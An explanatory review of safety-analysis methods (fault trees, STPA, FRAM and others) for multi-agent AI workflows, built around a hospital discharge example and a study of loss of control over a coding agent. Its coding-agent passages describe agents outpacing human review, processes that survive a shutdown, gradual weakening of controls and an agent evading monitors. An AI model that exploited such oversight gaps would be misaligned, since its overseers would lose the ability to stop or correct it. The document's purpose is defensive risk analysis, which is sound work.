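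Agents can also fail together because they share an input. In the blood test example, the dosing and interaction-check agents both rely on the morning's record, so even two completely different models would approve the wrong dose. The tree should include "the record is out of date" as a separate event. That event and the pharmacist's miss form a minimal cut set of only two events, a more direct path to harm than the other two cut sets.

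Engineers call this common-cause failure and usually handle it by assigning a fraction of each part's failures to a shared cause. Tunctürk and colleagues include such a fraction but have to choose its value, because they have no measurement of it. In their data, the two weaker models never failed together, although they should have done so in about three runs if their failures were independent. This could easily be chance, because each model's failures were concentrated on a few substances.

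A team can also avoid assuming anything about dependence. If a dosing error has a probability of 0.02 and a missed check 0.1, the two can occur together with any probability from 0 to 0.02. At the upper end, the check misses every dosing error, so the range isn't much help. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow such ranges by measuring how often groups of agents succeed together and calculating the worst case that fits those measurements. In one test, four agents all succeeded in 53% of 717 tasks. The method could guarantee a success rate of only 25% from data on pairs, but 41% with data on groups of three included. The guarantee applies to those four agents in that arrangement, so a level 3 workflow would need new measurements for each group of routes.

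### Order and spare parts

An ordinary fault tree does not represent the order of events, but dynamic fault trees add gates that do. *One Net Fits All* (2018) defines one of these, the priority-AND gate, as producing a failure only if its inputs occur in order from left to right. This gate suits the blood test example, where the dose is wrong if the records agent reads the record before the kidney result arrives, but right if the agent reads it afterwards.

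A spare gate represents backups. In *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019), the gate activates each spare once everything before it has failed, and the gate fails when no spare is left. The hospital could use one to model a backup dosing agent that starts only if the main one stops responding. Ordinary fault trees can't represent this accurately, because a part that is switched off until needed doesn't fail in the same way as one in constant use.

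In a dynamic fault tree, however, "dynamic" refers to the timing of failures, and the set of parts stays the same. *BDDs Strike Back* (2022), a paper on faster fault tree analysis, defines a dynamic tree over a given set of nodes. A helper that the orchestrator creates during the run therefore has no node. The analyst could add a generic node for such helpers, but wouldn't know what failure rate or gate to give it. Engineers can generate a new tree when a system reconfigures, as *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) does for a robot, but the analysis then happens during the run.

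### A risk score for one failure path

Karim and colleagues, in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, start from a single path along which a failure spreads and attach a Markov model to it. A Markov model is a set of states with a rate for moving from each state to the next. Theirs include safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic. The risk score for the path is

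risk = (*F* × *R* × *E* × *S* × *A*) / *K*.

*F* is how often the threat occurs, *R* how reachable the path is, *E* how easy it is to exploit, *S* the severity of the final outcome and *A* how far the harm spreads. *K* is the effectiveness of the controls, which the Markov model supplies:

*K* = P(catastrophe without the controls) / P(catastrophe with them).

Both probabilities apply to a fixed period. In the main example, a warehouse robot receives corrupted sensor data, which delays its decisions until it moves unsafely. Once this sequence has begun, the controls reduce the probability of catastrophe over 0.75 seconds from about 0.77 to 0.506, and *K* is 1.527.

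*K* depends on the route. In the discharge example, the independent check has a *K* of 0.004 / 0.0004 = 10 on a route that includes it and 1 on a route that skips it. If 5% of runs skip the check, its effectiveness across all runs is 6.9. A single rating for "the interaction check" would hide the difference between routes.

But someone has to supply the path first, so the method doesn't help find unlisted routes. Karim and colleagues also leave multi-agent systems, where several controls overlap, to future work. The robot's score is 2,563,283, with no physical or monetary unit, and they advise using it only for comparison. Even comparisons need care, because the formula uses the two probabilities only as a ratio. Controls that reduce the chance of catastrophe from 77% to 51% get the same *K* as controls that reduce it from 0.0077% to 0.0051%. The other five terms have to account for the difference,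 and in the robot example those are default values.

### Are the probabilities worth estimating?

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) argues that numbers let people compare risks, set limits and find out when they were wrong. Aviation regulators can require that failures which prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, but nobody can enforce a requirement that they be "very unlikely". A prediction that damage will rise tenfold is also easier to disprove than a prediction of a "significant" rise.

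The main objection is that AI agents have no usable base rates. Jackson and colleagues, who draw on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can identify the failure modes beforehand. They also criticise treating parameters as independent. The number of pairs that might be correlated rises from ten in a model with five parameters to 45 in a model with ten. Murray and colleagues accept that data are scarce and use structured expert estimates with ranges instead.

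Both papers are about risks to society, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, which nobody can repeat in a test. A hospital, by contrast, can test its own workflow on old or invented cases. It can also measure the parts of the tree separately, which takes far fewer runs than waiting for a top event that occurs about six times in 10,000.

How often the orchestrator takes a listed route is easier to estimate than how often the check misses an error. If 50 of 1,000 test runs skip the check, the true skip rate is probably between about 4% and 6.5%, a range that barely changes the total. But the same 1,000 runs would produce only about 20 dosing errors. If the check missed two of them, its true miss rate could be anywhere from 1% to 32%, and the total anywhere from 0.00025 to 0.0014.

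Suppose the hospital will accept one wrong dose per 1,000 discharges. With 5% of checks skipped, the workflow meets that limit only if the check misses fewer than about 21% of dosing errors, so 1,000 runs can't show whether it does. The hospital could plant 200 dosing errors instead. If the check missed 20, its miss rate on errors of that kind would probably be between 6% and 15%, which is below the 21% threshold.

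Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, however. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes and more that fit into a consistent argument, which checkers tend to accept. A better dosing agent could therefore make fewer errors while the check misses a larger share of them. If the error rate halved and the miss rate doubled, the risk on the checked route would stay at 0.0004. To get a usable miss rate, the hospital would have to test the check on errors the dosing agent had actually made, and repeat the test whenever it changed either model.

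Some requirements don't need a probability. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for unacceptable events. The hospital could likewise forbid any order that relies on an out-of-date record, however rarely the orchestrator would send such an order.

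## Does STPA find hazards in agent systems that the older methods miss?

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better than FMEA or a fault tree at identifying accidents in which every part works, such as the blood test case. Whether it finds more hazards overall is less certain. Comparisons in other industries mostly favour it, though by less than its developers suggest, and nobody seems to have compared it with the older methods on the same agent workflow.

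### Accidents as a problem of control

FMEA and fault trees treat an accident as the result of failures, so analysts look for parts that can break and for ways to stop one failure from causing the next. STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which accidents happen because nothing kept the system within safe limits. A broken part can be the reason, but bad instructions, late information, or two parts whose actions are each sensible but conflict can also lead to an accident.

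The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a day when rental cars could not drive off the ferries in Washington state. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, as every parked car does on a moving ferry. An engineer who tested the device for faults would have found none, because it worked as its makers intended.

In STAMP, a controller is any person, program or organisation that gives commands to achieve a goal. It receives feedback about the results and acts on its process model, which represents the state of the thing it controls. Many accidents start with a wrong process model. In another of Leveson and Thomas's examples, the Mars Polar Lander's software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The landing legs had produced a false signal as they unfolded, and the software treated it as touchdown.

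### The four steps on the discharge example

An STPA team first defines the losses and hazards. For the hospital, the loss is harm from a wrong medicine or dose, and the hazard is an order sent without a check against the current record. The team then reverses the hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that no order may go to the pharmacy without that check. A second constraint is that if an unchecked order is sent anyway, the hospital must find it and stop it before the patient takes the medicine. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming individual parts of the system at this stage. "The dosing agent misreads a weight", for example, is a cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, and a team that starts from one cause can easily overlook the others.

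Next, the team draws the control structure. Suppose the ward doctor can start or cancel a discharge. From top to bottom, the structure is:

- The ward doctor tells the orchestrator to start or cancel, and receives messages from the messaging agent.
- The orchestrator gives tasks to the four agents and sends orders to the pharmacy. It receives the agents' results and the pharmacy's confirmation.
- The records agent reads the patient's record. The other three agents work from what the orchestrator passes to them.
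- The pharmacy supplies the medicine to the patient and can reject an order.

Even this simple drawing shows a gap, since new test results go into the record but don't reach the orchestrator unless it calls the records agent again.

In the third step, the team takes each command and looks for situations in which it would be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action, and "send order" can produce one of each:

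| Type | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The orchestrator does not send the order when a patient who needs the medicine is about to leave |
| Given | The orchestrator sends the order when the record has changed since the dosing agent calculated the dose |
| Mistimed | The orchestrator sends the order before the interaction-check agent has replied |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The orchestrator keeps a repeat order active after the doctor has stopped the medicine |

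Withholding the order doesn't lead to the hazard the hospital listed, because no order goes out. Leveson and Thomas treat a mismatch like this as a sign that the list of hazards is incomplete. The team should add "the patient goes home without a medicine they need".

The last type applies only to commands that have a duration. A single order has none, so the example uses a repeat order that the pharmacy keeps filling until someone cancels it. If the orchestrator had a separate "cancel order" command, the team would record the same problem as a late cancellation.

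Every entry also has to describe the real situation, not what the controller believes. An entry such as "The orchestrator sends the order because it thinks the record is current" would mix up the unsafe action with its cause, and causes belong in the fourth step.

That step produces loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or why a safe command would have no effect. The second row of the table leads to the blood test case. The orchestrator keeps the morning's kidney result in its context, and nothing notifies it of the worse result at noon. Its set of results is already complete, so nothing obvious triggers another call to the records agent, and the orchestrator sends an order based on an outdated process model.

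The team could then have the record system notify the orchestrator of new results, or have the orchestrator's instructions require a fresh reading before every order. Neither is certain to work, because a language model's process model is hard to locate. An engineer can find the variable that stores the altitude in an autopilot, but the orchestrator has no single variable for kidney function, only text in its context and whatever the model infers from it. The model could receive the new result and still use the old one. Leveson and Thomas's list of causes includes this case, in which a controller receives correct feedback but misreads or ignores it. A stronger fix would be for the pharmacy tool to reject any order based on a reading older than the latest entry in the record.

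STPA also avoids much of the counting that makes FMEA unwieldy at level 3. The orchestrator has five commands, one for each agent and one for the pharmacy. With four types of unsafe control action, the team has 20 combinations to consider, compared with 5,460 routes. But the team still has to think of the situations in which each combination would be unsafe, and there could be any number of them.

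An FMEA team could have found the same scenario, and the fault tree included an "out-of-date record" event as soon as someone thought of it. In STPA, though, the team has to check what information each controller has when it gives a command. The discharge example isn't a fair test of whether this works, because it included the flaw from the start.

### STPA on a coding agent

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a more realistic case, an AI company that lets a coding agent work on the company's own software. They assembled a composite company from public documents, so their results describe a plausible arrangement and not a particular firm. By loss of control, they mean that people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious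 harm.

The analysis lists six losses, including theft of intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's code. It also lists eight hazards, including the agent acting faster than the people overseeing it can notice and respond. The control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself. The agent is also a controlled process, because it takes commands from the people above it as well as changing the code below it.

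Carlucci and colleagues derived 22 unsafe control actions from seven commands. None is of the type where a command stops too soon or lasts too long. This could be right, since that type applies only to commands with a duration, but it is worth checking. For example, a temporary permission might outlast the task it was for. They cover that case under another type, where the engineer fails to change permissions that exceed what the task needs.

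Carlucci and colleagues' most useful finding about the method is that the safety team's command to shut down a running copy of the agent can work perfectly but come after the agent has done the damage. They give two main explanations for the delay, which are that the team may recognise the problem but have to wait for a decision, or that the warning may sit in a queue before it reaches them. They cite a review delay of 30 minutes at the AI company OpenAI. An agent that took one action every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time.

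A test of whether the shutdown command works would miss this problem. The hospital could have a similar problem if the doctor cancelled a discharge after the patient had left with the medicine, even if the orchestrator obeyed at once.

STPA can produce a lot of material even from a small control structure. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to draft about 250 loss scenarios and a second copy of the model to group them into general patterns, 35 in the final table. They checked the scenarios but warn that a model's help can skew which ones people consider, so they treat the results as candidates, not a complete list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) takes up this problem by applying STPA to an analysis tool that uses a language model. The controllers include the model, the software that checks the model's output and an engineer. One hazard is that the tool emails a report while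 errors remain unresolved.

The second method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), starts from documents that describe how an organisation intends to run a system, so analysts can use it before a detailed design exists. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to published safety policies and laws, and found four control tasks that the documents assign to nobody. One was the authority to pause or restrict a model. They point out that someone inside a company may well have this authority even if no public document names them. A hospital could similarly ask, before it builds anything, who can take away the orchestrator's access to the pharmacy.

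### When every control works but the system still drifts

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), deals with harm that builds up without any single unsafe command. Analysts describe the work as a set of activities and note how much each one's result normally varies. They then look for acceptable variations that could combine into something dangerous. Each activity can have up to six aspects: its input, its output, the conditions it needs before it starts, the resources it uses, what regulates it, and its timing. Two activities are connected if the output of one supplies any of the other five aspects of the next.

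Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities, including writing code, reviewing it and monitoring the agent. They found four patterns:

- Correlated control drift. Over months, the company grants more exceptions, drops alerts that rarely find anything and lets reviewers fall behind. Each decision is reasonable, but they all weaken the controls in the same direction.
- Model swap discontinuity. The company upgrades the agent's model overnight, while the monitors remain tuned to the old one.
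- Codebase saturation. The agent writes more and more of the code and tests, so its own habits become the standard by which reviewers judge its later work.
- Rationale-anchored review. A reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, and ends up confirming the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

All four could affect the hospital. A pharmacist who sees the dosing agent's reasoning beside each dose may become worse at spotting errors, even with plenty of time to check. The fault tree would show only a higher probability that the pharmacist misses an error, not the reason for the increase.

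FRAM normally assumes that machines vary little and people account for most of the variation. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop this assumption for the coding agent because its output varies as much as a person's and depends as heavily on the situation. But the agent works at machine speed and without a person's sense of accountability. The researchers suggest FRAM may need a formal extension for activities that are neither human nor machine in the traditional sense.

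Carlucci and colleagues also kept a second assumption, that variation comes from people and systems doing their best. This may not always hold, since an agent that deliberately evaded its monitors would violate it. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but they had only documents about how the work should happen. Their patterns are therefore reasonable predictions, but they have no data on whether any company has experienced them.

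### Why they rejected the older methods

Carlucci and colleagues considered FMEA and fault trees but did not use them. They argue that FMEA lists how individual components fail and is less suited to risks that emerge from interactions. They also argue that fault trees trace harm back to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event, which may not exist if control erodes gradually.

These are good reasons to want another method, but they don't show that the older ones would have missed the same hazards. An FMEA team that included the shutdown command as an item could list "arrives too late" as a failure mode. A fault tree could include "warning delayed by 30 minutes" as a basic event. The drift pattern would be harder to fit into either, since it has no single failure or starting point. Carlucci and colleagues compare their results with tests of the AI model on its own, which would clearly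 miss problems in how a company organises its reviews. They did not run an FMEA or build a fault tree.

The study also did not test runtime choice. Its control structure has the same three controllers throughout, and the agent cannot add a fourth. One loss scenario mentions processes that the agent started and that keep running after someone shuts the agent down. They appear only as a reason the shutdown fails, although a process that can still change the code is arguably a controller itself. At level 4, an analyst would need to decide where such processes belong in the control structure before the orchestrator created them. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) adds a step to STPA for systems that change while running.

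An earlier paper, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), has a similar limit. Barrett and colleagues wrote prompts about AI for each part of STPA's basic control loop: the controller's way of deciding, its process model, the thing it controls, and the channels that carry commands and feedback. An analyst can use the prompts to look for causes that a general engineering checklist might leave out. Barrett and colleagues tried them on an invented intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They deliberately chose a simple type of control system and say that they have not yet fully addressed systems with several agents. Fillingham is an author of both papers, so they aren't entirely independent evidence that STPA suits AI.

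Other applications of STPA are appearing. Simon Mylius published an early one in 2025 on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) cites Leveson and Thomas's STPA handbook.

### How the methods compare in other industries

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison they cite, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. There is some logic to this because STAMP counts failures as one type of inadequate control, so an STPA team could in principle find everything that an FMEA team finds, though a real team might not.

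A study of a car's collision-avoidance system suggests that STPA may find some hazards that FMEA, an older method, misses, but also miss some that FMEA finds. One researcher used STPA and listed 22 hazards, while another used FMEA and listed 21. Eleven of the STPA hazards had no match in the FMEA, and eight of the FMEA hazards had no match in the STPA. One of those eight, a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, tied for the highest risk priority number in the FMEA. As STPA's supporters would expect, some of the hazards that only STPA found involved interactions between components, while none of those that only FMEA found did. STPA also gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors.

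Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared all three methods directly. They trained 21 students and divided them into three groups of seven. Each group applied each method to a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system). The researchers then counted the software safety requirements each group wrote, such as "the door must not open while the train is moving".

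| | STPA | FMEA | Fault tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements | 44.3% | 32.6% | 23.1% |
| Share of requirement types | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Average time in minutes | 116 | 94 | 88 |

The three figures in the first row add up to exactly 100%, so they show each method's share of the total output. They don't show how much each method missed, even though Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call them "recall", which usually means the proportion found of everything there is to find. The STPA groups produced about 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups but took 23% longer, so they produced only about 10% more per minute. They produced about 45% more per minute than the fault tree groups.

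The second row is better evidence for STPA, because a variety of requirements is more useful than several versions of the same one, but STPA's lead over FMEA in that row is small. Each group handed in one joint list per task, so the results come from nine lists in total, all written by people with little experience of safety analysis. STPA's longer time contradicts the claim that it takes fewer resources, although Abdulkhaleq and Wagner attribute the extra time to inexperience.

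The strongest result for STPA comes from a comparison with HAZOP (hazard and operability study) at a fertiliser plant, reported in Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). In HAZOP, a team goes through a plant looking for deviations such as "no flow". The HAZOP team had decades of experience and produced 436 recommended actions before the plant opened, but it missed the need to shut a gas valve in certain conditions. That omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team with less than half as many people and less than half the time then analysed the plant from the same kind of design information and anticipated the cause without knowing about the fire.

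This is more convincing than the student experiment because the teams were experts and a real accident provided the test, but it was only one accident at one plant. Leveson gives no total for the STPA team to compare with the 436, so it isn't clear how many of the HAZOP team's findings the STPA team would have missed. HAZOP is also a different method from FMEA and fault trees. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific studies have compared STPA with HAZOP, and says many of those used simple systems or inexperienced STPA teams.

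*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* concludes that STPA is a better choice than functional hazard analysis for systems in which several software-heavy parts interact. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), however, compares ordinary STPA with an extended version for systems that include machine learning. Ordinary STPA missed some hazards because it doesn't cover how developers build the learned component and covers what the component does in less detail. The extended version took longer and was more complicated to use.

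The comparisons support using STPA for agent workflows, where interactions and stale information matter so much, but they don't support dropping FMEA, which found a serious braking hazard that STPA missed. STPA also has no step for estimating likelihood. Carlucci and colleagues leave their findings unranked because the public record has no data on how often the problems occur. A hospital with 22 unsafe control actions and 250 scenarios would need another way to decide what to fix first, such as adding the most serious ones to a fault tree and measuring how often they happen.

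### How would anyone know that the list is complete?

Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are "provably complete". This is plausible for the types themselves, because a command is either absent or present, and a command that is present can only be wrong in its content, timing or duration. But the analysis can still be incomplete, because the team has to choose the controllers, commands and situations, and nothing in the method proves that it has found them all. If the hospital leaves the family doctor out of the control structure, applying the four types will never reveal a prescription that the family doctor writes on the same afternoon.

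*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* points out that it is difficult to tell whether any method finds all the causes of a hazard. One way would be to follow a system for its whole life and compare the analysis with what went wrong. Researchers usually compare methods with each other instead, which can show that one method lists more causes than another but not how many causes both miss.

The overlap between the two lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed, much as biologists estimate a fish population from the share of marked fish in a second catch. In the collision-avoidance study, STPA found 13 of the 21 hazards in the FMEA, or 62%. If it found 62% of all hazards, and it found 22, the total is about 22 / 0.62 = 35. The two lists together contain 30, so about five hazards would be on neither. The real number is probably higher because the calculation assumes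 that all hazards are equally easy to find. Obvious hazards tend to end up on both lists, which makes the lists look more complete than they are.

The result also depends on who does the analysis. In the car study, each method had a different analyst, so some of the differences may come from the analysts rather than the methods. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for methods that rely on judgement, and present their own findings as "one defensible application". They don't measure how large the differences would be, but their own models vary greatly with the chosen level of detail. The STECA model of the company has 15 controllers, while the STPA model has three.

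Medical teams have run into the same problem. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* applies STPA to a radiotherapy system that adjusts to the patient's movements during treatment. Most of the analysts came from outside the department. This saved the clinical staff a lot of work, but according to the paper, the team may have overlooked some scenarios. The team also prioritised scenarios partly based on the department's recent experiences, so another hospital couldn't simply adopt the same priorities.

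A hospital could reduce this dependence by having two teams analyse the discharge workflow separately before comparing results. If only one team drew the missing connection between the record and the orchestrator, the hospital would have found a hazard that a single team could easily have missed. The hospital could also check every later incident and near miss against the list of loss scenarios. An incident that matched none of them would show that the analysis had a gap, although a year without such an incident wouldn't show that the analysis was complete.

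## What happens to STPA when the control structure changes during a run?

A hospital team can still use STPA to identify losses and hazards when an orchestrator creates new agents, but it can no longer draw the control structure once and rely on it. If the drawing omits a controller, the later steps will miss that controller's unsafe commands and the reasons it might give them. Analysts can recover much of what would be missed by drawing a placeholder for agents that don't exist yet and by treating the creation of an agent as a command that can itself be unsafe.

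### Where the analysis breaks

Suppose the hospital runs the discharge workflow at level 4 and has already handled the blood test case by telling the orchestrator to reread the record before every order. At eleven o'clock, the orchestrator rereads the record and sends an order, which the pharmacy rejects because the medicine is out of stock. The orchestrator creates a helper agent to find and order an equivalent medicine. It gives the helper the pharmacy tool and copies the patient's kidney result into its instructions. At noon, a blood test shows that the patient's kidney function has dropped. At one o'clock, the helper finds a substitute and orders it at a dose for healthy kidneys. The orchestrator followed its instructions, but they covered only the orders it sent itself.

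The first step of the STPA still applies when the control structure changes during a run. The hospital can keep the same loss and hazard, because neither mentions a particular agent. Carlucci and colleagues list a similarly general hazard for their coding agent, a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. That hazard would still be worth looking for if the agent created other agents.

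The analysis fails at the control structure. The diagram has no box for the helper and no arrow from the helper to the pharmacy, so nobody has a reason to notice that new test results don't reach the helper. The helper also brings at least three new commands, since the orchestrator can create it and stop it, and the helper can send orders. These three commands add 12 combinations of command and type to the original 20, and the team hasn't considered any of them. One describes the accident, in which the helper sends the order when the record has changed since the orchestrator wrote the helper's instructions. The team has no loss scenario for this because it never asked what information the helper would have.

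Level 3 doesn't cause this problem because the team can draw every connection the orchestrator might use. If the orchestrator fails to use one, for example by not asking for the record again, the team can treat that as a withheld command. The diagram will contain more connections than any single run uses, but it won't be missing a controller.

A team that heard about the helper could add it to the control structure and repeat the later steps. But the students in Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's experiment took 116 minutes on average to do an STPA, while an orchestrator could create a helper and the helper could send its order, all within a minute.

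### Systems whose members come and go

Engineers met this problem before language model agents existed, in systems of systems, which are groups of independent systems that cooperate on a task and can join or leave while it is under way. *Towards a Risk Analysis Method for Systems of Systems* (Pettersson, Axelsson and colleagues, 2023) applies STPA to the response to the July 2014 forest fire in Västmanland, Sweden. The operation began with two municipalities, about 30 firefighters and a helicopter. By the end, 2,300 people had taken part, including soldiers, police, volunteers and foreign aircrews, and the county administrative board had taken control.

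The researchers studied 20 documents about the fire and found that a single control structure couldn't represent the whole operation. An analysis of the opening hours missed dangers that appeared later, while an analysis of the height of the crisis didn't show where those dangers had come from. For example, the crews' communication devices had 12-hour batteries. Nobody provided spares because 12 hours was enough in normal conditions, but crews in the forest had trouble communicating once the batteries ran out.

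Pettersson and colleagues worked around the changing structure by dividing the timeline into frames, periods in which the structure stayed the same, and analysing each frame separately. They used two frames and left the transitions between them to later research. This is a serious gap for agent workflows, because the orchestrator makes its mistake during a transition, when it creates the helper and gives it a copied result instead of access to the record. The researchers also knew from official reports how the operation had grown, while a hospital would have to guess its frames beforehand.

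At least one problem in the study did not come from the changing structure. Outdated maps delayed the first efforts to find the fire by more than 40 minutes. An outdated map is a wrong process model, and analysts could have found it with an STPA of the first crews alone.

Repeating the analysis after every change would be thorough but a lot of work. The SUCCESS Project Team (2020) studied a Volvo quarry where driverless haulers work alongside machines with human drivers, and concluded that STPA could identify hazards from reconfiguration only to a limited extent. The team expected it to take a huge effort to revisit the complete control structure and search for unsafe control actions again whenever the site changed its routes or machines. The quarry might change from one day to the next, but an orchestrator changes its control structure faster than that. In *Towards a Unified Approach to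 System-of-Systems Risk Analysis Based on Systems Theory*, Axelsson (2020) likewise argues that analysts need a way to handle different configurations without redoing the whole analysis for each one.

Another option is to leave space in the control structure diagram for controllers that may be added later. Kobetski and Axelsson (2017) tried this in *Towards Safe and Secure Systems of Systems*, where they evaluated STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, on a platoon of two vehicles. Platooning vehicles drive very close together, partly under automatic control, to save fuel. Even in this simple example, the analysis found 34 unsafe control actions, such as the route manager failing to dissolve the platoon where the rules forbid platooning.

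The design didn't specify whether a driver had to approve each new platoon, so Kobetski and Axelsson marked that part of the structure with a dashed line. They also left a placeholder for a controller above the route manager, in case someone added one. This let them ask what would happen if that controller sent the route manager a wrong instruction, before anyone had designed the controller. They left open how to reassign safety tasks when a vehicle leaves the platoon.

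### Checking combinations of states

Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat (2019) studied the same Volvo quarry in *A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems*. A fleet control server directs eight driverless haulers, and an operator can take over any of them by remote control. An ordinary STPA of a takeover identified 15 unsafe control actions. But STPA examines one command at a time, and the researchers wanted to check whether the machines agreed about who was in control.

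Baumgart and colleagues added a simulation with Petri nets. A Petri net shows each state as a circle, with a marker in the circle for the current state. Transitions move the markers between circles, and the modeller can delay a transition to imitate slow communication. They drew separate nets for a hauler, the remote control and the server, connected them, and ran the combined net.

In one simulation, the hauler ended up with markers in both "automatic" and "remote". A real hauler can't be in both states, but the result showed that it could receive conflicting requests and end up in the wrong one. This could happen if an operator hands a hauler back by mistake and immediately asks for it again, but the server has already told the hauler to switch to automatic.

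A careful team could have found this scenario with STPA, because the fourth step covers delays and wrong process models. Baumgart and colleagues conclude that STPA makes it impossible to find scenarios like this, which therefore seems too strong. The simulation's advantage is that nobody had to think of the scenario first.

The number of states limits this approach. Baumgart and colleagues modelled one hauler with two states. If the server keeps its own record of the hauler's state, there are 2 × 2 = 4 combinations of actual and recorded state, and the record is wrong in two of them. For all eight haulers there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, and every record is right in only 2⁸ = 256 of them.

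A similar count for the discharge workflow could use five yes-or-no variables, four for whether the orchestrator and the dosing, interaction-check and messaging agents each have the latest record, and one for whether the order has gone out. That gives 2⁵ = 32 states. Each added helper doubles the number, so adding ten brings it to 32,768.

Software can search that many states easily, but someone has to build the nets, and nobody can build one for a helper whose task is still unknown. The real number of states is also far higher, because an agent's knowledge is a body of text rather than one of two values. Even for the quarry, Baumgart and colleagues warn that large nets are hard to maintain and that it is hard to show a net is correct. In *STPD*, Harel (2026) proposes grouping the states into a few defined scenarios and allowing only cautious actions when none fits, but the workflow would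 still have to detect that none fits.

Analysts can also reduce the detail. In the short workshop paper *Defining a Method to Perform Effective Hazard Analysis for a Directed SoS* (SoS stands for system of systems), Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat report that the work involved made it hard to complete both an FMEA and an STPA of the quarry. Their remedy was to represent each system as a single box and ignore what happens inside it.

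The hospital could go further and draw the orchestrator and all its helpers as one box. The structure would then stay the same regardless of the number of helpers, and "sends the order when the record has changed" would apply to all of them. But the diagram would no longer show the orchestrator passing the kidney result to the helper, so the team would lose the explanation of why this happens.

### Putting the source of change into the drawing

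Simon Diemert and Jens Weber instead treat whatever makes the changes as part of the control structure. They study self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour or structure while running. Each has a managed system, which does the main work and acts on the outside world, and a managing system, which monitors the managed system and changes its configuration.

*Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) uses a water heater as its example. The managed system heats the water, and the managing system adjusts the heating controller's settings so the water reaches a new target temperature in under 60 seconds. The hazard is water leaving the heater at more than 90°C for over two seconds.

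The managing system has four components. A monitor collects data, an analyser decides whether a change is necessary and which configurations are possible, a planner picks one, and an executor applies it. They share a store of knowledge about the system, its surroundings and its goals. Probes bring in data from the managed system, and effectors make the changes to it.

In *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023), Diemert and Weber treat the four components as STPA controllers and the knowledge store as their shared process model. A team can then ask how a decision to change the system could be unsafe, just as it would for a command to the heater. Most earlier methods for such systems assumed that the managing system made its changes correctly.

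The method adds one step to STPA, in which the team sorts each kind of change, or adaptation, into one of four types based on what the team can show in advance about the change's safety. The type determines what the team has to check.

| Type | What the team can show in advance | Water heater example | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The change doesn't affect safety functions | A separate device shuts off the water and power if the water gets too hot | Could probes or effectors disturb a safety function, for example by overloading a processor? |
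| I | Every configuration is on a list and safe in all conditions | Ten settings, none of which can overheat the water | Could the managing system use a configuration that isn't on the list, or apply one incorrectly? Could the list become corrupted? |
| II | Every configuration is on a list, but its safety depends on conditions | A powerful setting for fast-flowing water below 2°C | Could the managing system use a configuration in the wrong conditions, perhaps because its data are late, wrong or missing? |
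| III | The team can't list the configurations or can't show that they are safe | A new neural network that the heater tests in simulation first | The same as for Type II, and could the switch to a safe fallback come late or not at all? Could the goals be outdated or in conflict? |

The Type III heater also keeps monitoring the water after it has made a change. If the water spends too long within 5% of the limit, for example more than 60 seconds in an hour, the heater resets its controller.

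Diemert and Weber applied the method to the water heater and to two systems that other researchers had described. One, Delta IoT, is a network of wireless sensors that reports incidents to security staff, and the other, UNDERSEA, is an unmanned underwater vehicle that collects data.

| | Water heater | Delta IoT | UNDERSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of adaptation | II | III | III |
| Hazards | 1 | 2 | 3 |
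| Unsafe control actions | 8 | 29 | 45 |
| Loss scenarios | 12 | 33 | 60 |
| Safety measures | 15 | 48 | 50 |

In one UNDERSEA scenario, a sensor slows down and the managing system has a wrong model of how the vehicle's speed affects accuracy. It sets a speed too high for the sensors, so the vehicle records inaccurate data even if no motor or steering part fails.

The numbers show that analysts can apply the method, but not that it finds more than ordinary STPA, because Diemert and Weber didn't compare the two. The scenario counts also partly reflect their decision to write only one or two scenarios for each unsafe control action, since there were too many possible combinations to list.

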